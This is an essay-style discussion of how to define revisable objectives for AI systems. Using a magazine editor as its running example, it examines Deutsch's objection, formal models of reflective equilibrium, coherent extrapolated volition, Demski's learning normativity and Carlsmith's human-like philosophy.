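Großmann's argument works well against a single permanent target, but it doesn't show that a changing target must be ill-defined. For a narrow task, a magazine could specify in advance that the informed editor judges accuracy, that new readers judge clarity, and that the system doesn't choose the editor or the readers. Großmann accepts that systems can meet narrow objectives under restricted conditions. On broader questions, some philosophers propose that people should agree on a fair process instead of a fixed set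 of values. Großmann replies that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Moving it can still be progress, because people who can't agree on which of two editors is right may well agree that the system shouldn't choose which editor judges it.

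## Making the revision of criteria part of the objective

So far the builder has responded to each change in the editor's standard by rebuilding f. A more ambitious plan would include the revision in the objective, so that the system works towards a standard that improves as people learn. David Deutsch's objection applies directly to this plan, because he thinks open-ended thought has no objective that anyone could specify in advance.

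### Deutsch's objection

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), discusses how to build an artificial general intelligence, by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively.
2. Objectives are ideas too. People create them during the search and keep improving them.
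3. So the search has no predetermined objective, and no fixed test can establish whether a given output is a success.
4. The usual way to build an AI program is to define a testable objective and train the program to meet it.
5. So this technique cannot produce a program that thinks.

For example, an editor looking for the clearest explanation of why people dream may decide that the interesting question is why they forget most of their dreams. A function that scored answers to the old question would then be useless, however well it matched the editor's original taste.

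Deutsch accepts fixed objectives for narrow tasks. He thinks they suit chess programs, which improved because programmers kept confining the search to moves likely to lead to a win. But a person can play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. The objection hardly applies if the magazine's editor does all the revising of the criteria and the system only searches, but it becomes relevant when the system is supposed to do some of the revising itself.

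Deutsch also expects that people will recognise a thinking program, but that this partial ability won't help them build one. The editor who could recognise draft B was in a similar position. As a general claim this would be too pessimistic, because reward models show that recognising good answers can help a great deal in training a system to write them. But Deutsch's point is about programs that choose their own aims, which is a lot more than answering a question somebody else has set.

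### New ideas and new criteria

Deutsch argues that a program confined to a fixed goal can't be creative, because its builders have designed it without the capacity to consider most ideas. He makes a separate claim that criteria of success change during an inquiry, so nobody can write them down beforehand.

The AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against the claim about creativity. The test was fixed, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, yet the AI found an argument that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. It is hard to say how new the proof's ideas are, though, because it came only as Lean code.

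The proof provides little evidence about the claim about criteria, because experts had already agreed on what would count as proving the hypothesis. Better evidence would be a system that found a reason to replace the original question and persuaded the people who had asked it that the new question was better.

The argument about criteria has a gap, however. If objectives change during the search, the builder can't write down the final verdicts in advance, but may still be able to encode the method for revising the objectives. Similarly, a constitution can specify how to amend the law without specifying what the law will be in fifty years.

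Deutsch might accept part of this reply. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks all thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. But he thinks the criticism has to be creative too, and he wants the program's methods and criteria to be its own. He would presumably object to any method that the program could never improve.

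### Reflective equilibrium

A well-known candidate for a method of revision comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who proposed it in the 1950s to explain what justifies the rules of logic. If a rule leads to an inference that people can't accept, they should amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend, they should reject the inference. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which people have adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other.

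Suppose the editor adopts the principle that an answer must never present a guess as a fact, then reads a very funny draft that does so as an obvious joke. The editor can add an exception for jokes or decide that the draft was unacceptable after all. Either change may conflict with other principles or judgements, so the editor keeps revising both until they agree. Norman Daniels promoted a "wide" version of the method, in which the result must also fit background theories, such as psychological theories of how readers interpret jokes.

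The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method of reflective equilibrium seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is more likely after a run of heads. Someone with this intuition could adopt a principle that agrees with it, and the two would then be in equilibrium.

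Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that wide reflective equilibrium puts pressure on someone who accepts the gambler's fallacy, because the fallacy conflicts with probability theory. This reply works for people who have good reason to accept probability theory. For others, Beisbart and Brun say that justification depends on a person's situation, and that no method should have to turn arbitrary starting points into sensible results. That seems a fair defence of the gambler, but it is less reassuring to a publisher, who wants an editor's answers to be correct as well as justified given the editor's situation.

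### Five drafts and two principles

Many critics have called the method too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them with a model that a computer can run. It starts with a pool of sentences about some topic, along with their negations and a list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences they currently accept. Their theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. In the paper's main examples, the score of a theory and a set of commitments is

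Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how much of what the person believed at the start has survived. Beisbart and Brun explain, in their discussion of objections, why account isn't enough. The editor could turn every judgement into a principle and stop there if systematicity didn't count, or pick any neat theory and change every judgement to suit it if the starting point didn't count.

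The seven sentences in the paper's example are bare symbols. The same logical structure fits a choice between two principles for deciding which of five new drafts, P to T, to print. The honesty principle is to print a draft exactly when it admits what scientists don't know, and the readability principle is to print it exactly when it is easy to follow.

| Draft | Admits what scientists don't know? | Easy to follow? | Honesty principle | Readability principle |
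|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Unclear | Print | No verdict |
| Q | Yes | No | Print | Reject |
| R | Yes | Yes | Print | Print |
| S | No | Yes | Reject | Print |
| T | Unclear | Yes | No verdict | Print |

The editor would like to print all five and hasn't yet taken a view on either principle. The principles contradict each other about Q and S, so no consistent theory can contain both.

With seven sentences in the pool (not counting negations), the formulas are

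account = 1 − (penalties / 7)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the theory's content))²

faithfulness = 1 − (initial commitments dropped or reversed / 7)²

The penalty in the account formula is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the editor doesn't yet hold.

Suppose the editor keeps all five judgements and makes each one a principle. Printing Q contradicts the readability principle and printing S contradicts the honesty principle, so this theory also implies that both principles are false. The editor does not yet hold either conclusion, so the penalties come to 0.6. Account is 1 − (0.6/7)² = 0.993, but systematicity is only 1 − (4/7)² = 0.673. Faithfulness is 1, and Z is 0.818.

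Suppose the editor keeps the five judgements but adopts a theory with two principles, the readability principle and "print P". The theory contradicts the judgement about Q, for a penalty of 1. It also implies the readability principle and that the honesty principle is false, for penalties of 0.3 each. Account falls to 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948, systematicity rises to 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980, and Z is 0.970. The theory therefore scores much better than a list that gets every draft right, even though it gets one wrong.

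The program looks for the best theory given the current commitments, then for the best commitments given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Starting from the editor's five judgements, it can go like this:

| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt the readability principle and "print P" as the theory | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
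| 2 | Accept everything the theory implies, including rejecting Q | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Remove "print P" from the theory | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Stop having a view about P | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Removing "print P" always raises the systematicity part of the score by 0.011. At step 1 it would have lowered the account part by 0.030, so it wasn't worthwhile. By step 3 it lowers the account part by only 0.007, because the formula squares the penalties, so one new mismatch matters less when everything else fits.

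The editor ends up with a tidy standard based on readability. But at step 1, the honesty principle combined with "print T" would have scored the same. The program breaks such ties at random, and the other choice would have led to a standard based on honesty, so chance can determine which of two opposed standards the method produces. If the editor had wanted to reject S from the beginning, there would have been no tie and the program would have chosen the honesty principle.

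The result also depends on the weights. At step 4 the editor gives up a judgement only because account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. With weights of 0.33 and 0.12 instead of 0.35 and 0.10, the editor would still want to print P, as an exception that the theory doesn't explain. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such trade-offs, and they leave open whether the topic, the person or the method itself should fix them. Kuhn's problem of choosing weights for simplicity and accuracy therefore also arises within the method of revision.

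### Do different starting points lead to the same standard?

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points. In 95% of runs it ended at the highest score available from that starting point, and in 75% of those the final theory implied all of the final commitments and nothing else. They call a state that meets both conditions a full equilibrium.

A larger study, *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023), used 13,000 random sets of logical relations between seven sentences, with two random starting points for each, representing two people. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one. When both people's starting points led to only one full equilibrium, it was the same one in only 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%).

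People can still move closer together without agreeing completely. The share of pairs whose views were logically compatible rose from 7% at the start to 31% in equilibrium. Part of this rise probably comes from people removing contradictions in their own views rather than moving towards each other, because many of the random starting points contradicted themselves and so were incompatible with everything. Pairs also matched on individual sentences slightly more often in equilibrium.

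Freivogel also tested the objection that the method could justify anything, by running the program from all 2,186 possible starting points in each of 30 further sets of relations. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different equilibria among them, so the method eliminates most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in one equilibrium and its negation in another. Whatever verdict the editor might reach about a draft, there may be a starting point from which it survives.

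The people in these simulations never talk to one another. In a model by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter, described in *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025), a group was more likely to settle on one principle if its members communicated more. But *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a few equilibria, even when every member was sure to reach one. And when people agree because they have copied each other, their agreement doesn't make them more likely to be right.

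These percentages should not be read as forecasts for real people. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model and found that the results depend crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, so they drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

### A pool of sentences that never grows

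The model starts with a fixed pool of all the relevant sentences and the logical relations between them. The editor can change their mind about any sentence in the pool but can't add one. Suppose the editor notices for the first time that some drafts are condescending. If the pool contains no sentence about condescension, the program can't represent what the editor has learned, so it can't decide whether avoiding condescension should become a criterion.

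Adding sentences along the way would undermine some of the model's guarantees. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process never lowers the score and always ends, but both proofs assume a fixed, finite pool of sentences. An eighth sentence on which neither the editor nor the theory takes a view would raise the score at step 1 from 0.970 to 0.975, because the formula would divide the same penalties by 8 instead of 7. So a higher score would not necessarily mean a better standard, and the process might never end if people kept thinking of new sentences.

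The program also relies on an exhaustive search. Freivogel notes that a realistic application could easily involve more than a hundred sentences, and a hundred sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of views.

The model is therefore a good reply to the complaint that nobody could make reflective equilibrium precise, but it leaves Deutsch's claim about criteria almost untouched. He was describing people who create new objectives, whereas the simulated editor chooses among sentences that somebody else wrote. (Methods that revise rubrics during training can add new criteria, but they still need some way to tell which ones are improvements.)

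### What people would conclude after ideal reflection

A different proposal leaves the new ideas to imagined versions of people. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. For the magazine, f(x) would be the mark the editor would give answer x after studying all the research on sleep, considering every argument and taking as long as necessary.

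This function is fixed, but the standard it uses may be one nobody holds today. The imaginary editor could notice condescension, decide that it matters, and stop caring about something that seems important now. Formally, then, a fixed objective can allow for criteria that people create during an inquiry.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which covers the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky expected the paper to stay roughly current until late June, when he planned to have a new insight, but according to a note in the text, the insight took two days.

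Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, understood themselves perfectly and had more self-control. The AI would follow these wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably share them. If half of humanity would end up favouring honesty and half readability, for example, the AI would have no instruction to prefer either. Arbital presents this as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident they can give it such a complicated target.

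Few people would object to correcting the editor's factual mistakes about sleep. But LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also includes the condition that we "were more the people we wished we were", which is harder to defend because it depends on what people wish now. An insecure editor might wish to be someone who enjoys obscure writing. The order in which the imaginary editor hears the arguments could matter too, much as a random choice at step 1 decided between honesty and readability. The proposal is thus a version of the privileged objective that privileges a state of mind nobody has ever been in.

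Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal mathematically precise. Roughly, the proposal uses measurements of a real person's brain to define a hypothetical person in a simulated environment, with enormous computing power and as much time as they need to think. The value of an outcome is whatever this process would eventually output. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate way to control AI, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

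Nobody could run this calculation, so a system would have to estimate the result. The estimate would be a proxy, as vulnerable to optimisation as any other. It is also unclear why the verdict of someone who had thought for a million years should have authority over the magazine, since that person might have very little in common with the editor.

### By what standard is the method judged?

Each of these proposals takes as fixed something people could reasonably question. The formal model takes its goals and weights as fixed, and ideal reflection takes the conditions of reflection as fixed.

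Suppose the magazine revises its rubric whenever enough readers complain. After a year, the builder finds that most complaints came from readers who dislike being told that scientists are unsure, so the rubric has drifted towards overconfidence. The builder switches to revising the rubric whenever readers fail a test of what they have learned. That looks like an improvement, but judging whether it is one requires a standard for comparing methods of revision. A fixed standard could be as flawed as counting complaints was, while a revisable one would need another standard to revise it by, and so on. The regress stops only if some standard goes unexamined or if standards can be used to help judge themselves.

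The philosopher Catherine Elgin accepts that people can use standards to help judge those same standards. On her version of reflective equilibrium, people have to justify a whole account, which includes both their judgements and the standards for evaluating them. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether the method's goals can be revised in the same way. Some circularity of this kind is unavoidable, since people can only check their memory with the help of other memories. But it can also protect a mistake. If a magazine's editors ignored all criticism from people who disagreed with their methods, they would never hear a reason to change them.

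The regress may matter less in practice. The builder can try several reasonable ways of comparing the complaints rule with the learning test. If all of them favour the test, the magazine can adopt it without deciding which comparison is correct. However, the comparisons could all share a flaw, and this approach doesn't help when they disagree.

### Demski's answer to the regress

The AI researcher Abram Demski proposes building systems that can learn at every level of the regress. Demski's main model is language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, and the rules in textbooks have exceptions. Correct English isn't simply whatever people say either, because people make mistakes. Children still learn to speak it well. Demski calls the general project "learning normativity", meaning learning what is correct when no rule, example or judge is completely reliable.

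*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that such a system should, first, have no perfect loss function at any level. (A loss function is an objective that a system tries to minimise.) The magazine's system would be uncertain about f, about how to learn f from the editor's comments, and about how to improve that way of learning.

The system should also be able to reinterpret past feedback. Suppose the editor has marked fifty drafts as "too long", and the system has learned to write shorter answers. It later turns out that the editor says this about any draft that bores them, including some short ones. The system should then treat all fifty comments as evidence about dullness rather than length.

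People can comment on only a few levels of the regress, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to others. For instance, if the editor is unusually harsh on Friday afternoons, the system should be careful with any marks, suggestions for the rubric, or opinions about how to revise rubrics that the editor gives at those times.

Finally, people should be able to criticise every part of the system's way of thinking, as well as its answers. If one part produced answers and another learned from criticism and supervised the first, nobody could correct the supervising part, which might be just as faulty.

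A commenter on the post suggested that a system could log its thoughts and have one component read the log and modify the system, sometimes including that component. The commenter saw a risk that the system would accidentally remove its ability to make further good changes. According to the reply, the problem is harder than it looks because each of the system's hypotheses has to include a claim about how to evaluate hypotheses, so the system's trust in a hypothesis can depend on its trust in that same hypothesis. One new observation may also change its trust in many hypotheses indirectly, because other hypotheses that count for or against them have gained or lost credibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't seem to cover this. Each requirement might be easy to meet on its own, but the solutions might not work together.

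Demski tried the idea with nested quantilisers. A quantiliser needs a score, a set of ordinary answers and a fraction q. In Demski's design, other quantilisers choose all three, further quantilisers choose what those use, and so on until another round would make no difference. The design didn't fully work, because the system couldn't properly reinterpret feedback. Each piece of feedback had a lasting effect that depended on how people first translated it for the system. It also wasn't clear that people could correct the whole process.

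### Objections to learning at every level

Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in 2021, doubts that language is a good model, because languages have no single correct usage for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, and readers differ in how much implausibility they tolerate in a story. A system could still be better than people at many separate writing tasks, but not by getting closer to one ideal.

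This is a fair point about language as a whole, but it weakens the agenda only a little. The goal is good answers for the magazine's own readers, and a system could learn which norms apply there without extending them to novels.

Jérémy's objections to the ways of stopping the regress are more serious. Learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, because the system needs feedback to learn that too. Combining all the levels in one learner requires something useful at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, but this leaves open what would correct the way the learner applies that preference. If a single level evaluates itself, the result will depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Two such systems might examine themselves thoroughly and still reach different conclusions about the same feedback, as pairs of simulated people did in Freivogel's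 study.

Jérémy doesn't count this as a refutation, since a research agenda is supposed to describe unsolved problems. He also notes that the original statement of the agenda contains no argument that its requirements are necessary for safety, although *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* later gave some reasons.

A more practical concern is that feedback at higher levels may be less reliable as well as scarcer. The editor is good at judging drafts and may be able to say whether a rubric is fair. But if asked for a good rule for revising the rules for revising rubrics, they might give an answer that any sensible person would reject after seeing one example. The builder could reduce this problem by showing the editor which drafts would win under each rule, so that the editor would still mostly be judging drafts.

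### Objectively correct or merely ours

All of these methods extend a standard from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks whether there is an objectively correct way to do this. Philosophers often propose an analysis of a concept such as knowledge or morality, test it on strange cases, and adjust both the analysis and their judgments about the cases until they reach a reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do the same, because they will meet situations very unlike those in which people's concepts developed.

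Carlsmith gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. People who start from similar moral practices could extend them to this case in different ways, and perhaps no extension is the correct one. Many people would still care which one an AI system adopted. They might want it to reason as they would, simply because that way of reasoning is theirs. Carlsmith therefore describes the aim as "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy.

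The magazine could face a similar question if it began publishing answers that adapt to each reader. The system might leave out a serious doubt about a theory of dreams for a reader who would only be confused by it. The editor has always wanted honest answers, but has only judged answers that were the same for everyone. One editor might conclude that honesty requires telling every reader about the doubt, and another that it requires leaving each reader with the most accurate picture they can manage. Both conclusions could fit all the magazine's past judgements.

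If one of them is objectively correct, then at least one editor has made a mistake, and better reasoning should eventually expose it. Carlsmith suggests that different kinds of intelligent being would probably converge in this way on how to do science or mathematics. If neither is objectively correct, the editors may still disagree after reasoning better, and the builder has to choose whose way of extending concepts to copy. Whether there is an objectively correct answer may also vary between criteria. Whether an adapted answer leaves readers with false beliefs is a factual matter the magazine can test, but whether it is condescending may depend on how people happen to feel about being treated differently.

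Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced systems will be able to reason as people would on reflection, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to. Asking people to settle each difficult case won't always work. Suppose a system has to determine whether some way of presenting an argument would be manipulative. It may be able to predict that people will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, in which case its choice of wording would determine the answer.

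Carlsmith doesn't think systems need to match human reasoning exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and many borderline cases have low stakes. A system that tries to be reasonably honest will also run into fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

But if the right way to extend a standard depends only on us, a builder can't derive it from logic or from facts about the world. They have to learn it from people, who, as Carlsmith points out, may not clearly understand their own method. An editor who can't say why draft B "just seems right" will probably also struggle to say how that feeling should apply to a kind of answer nobody has written yet.
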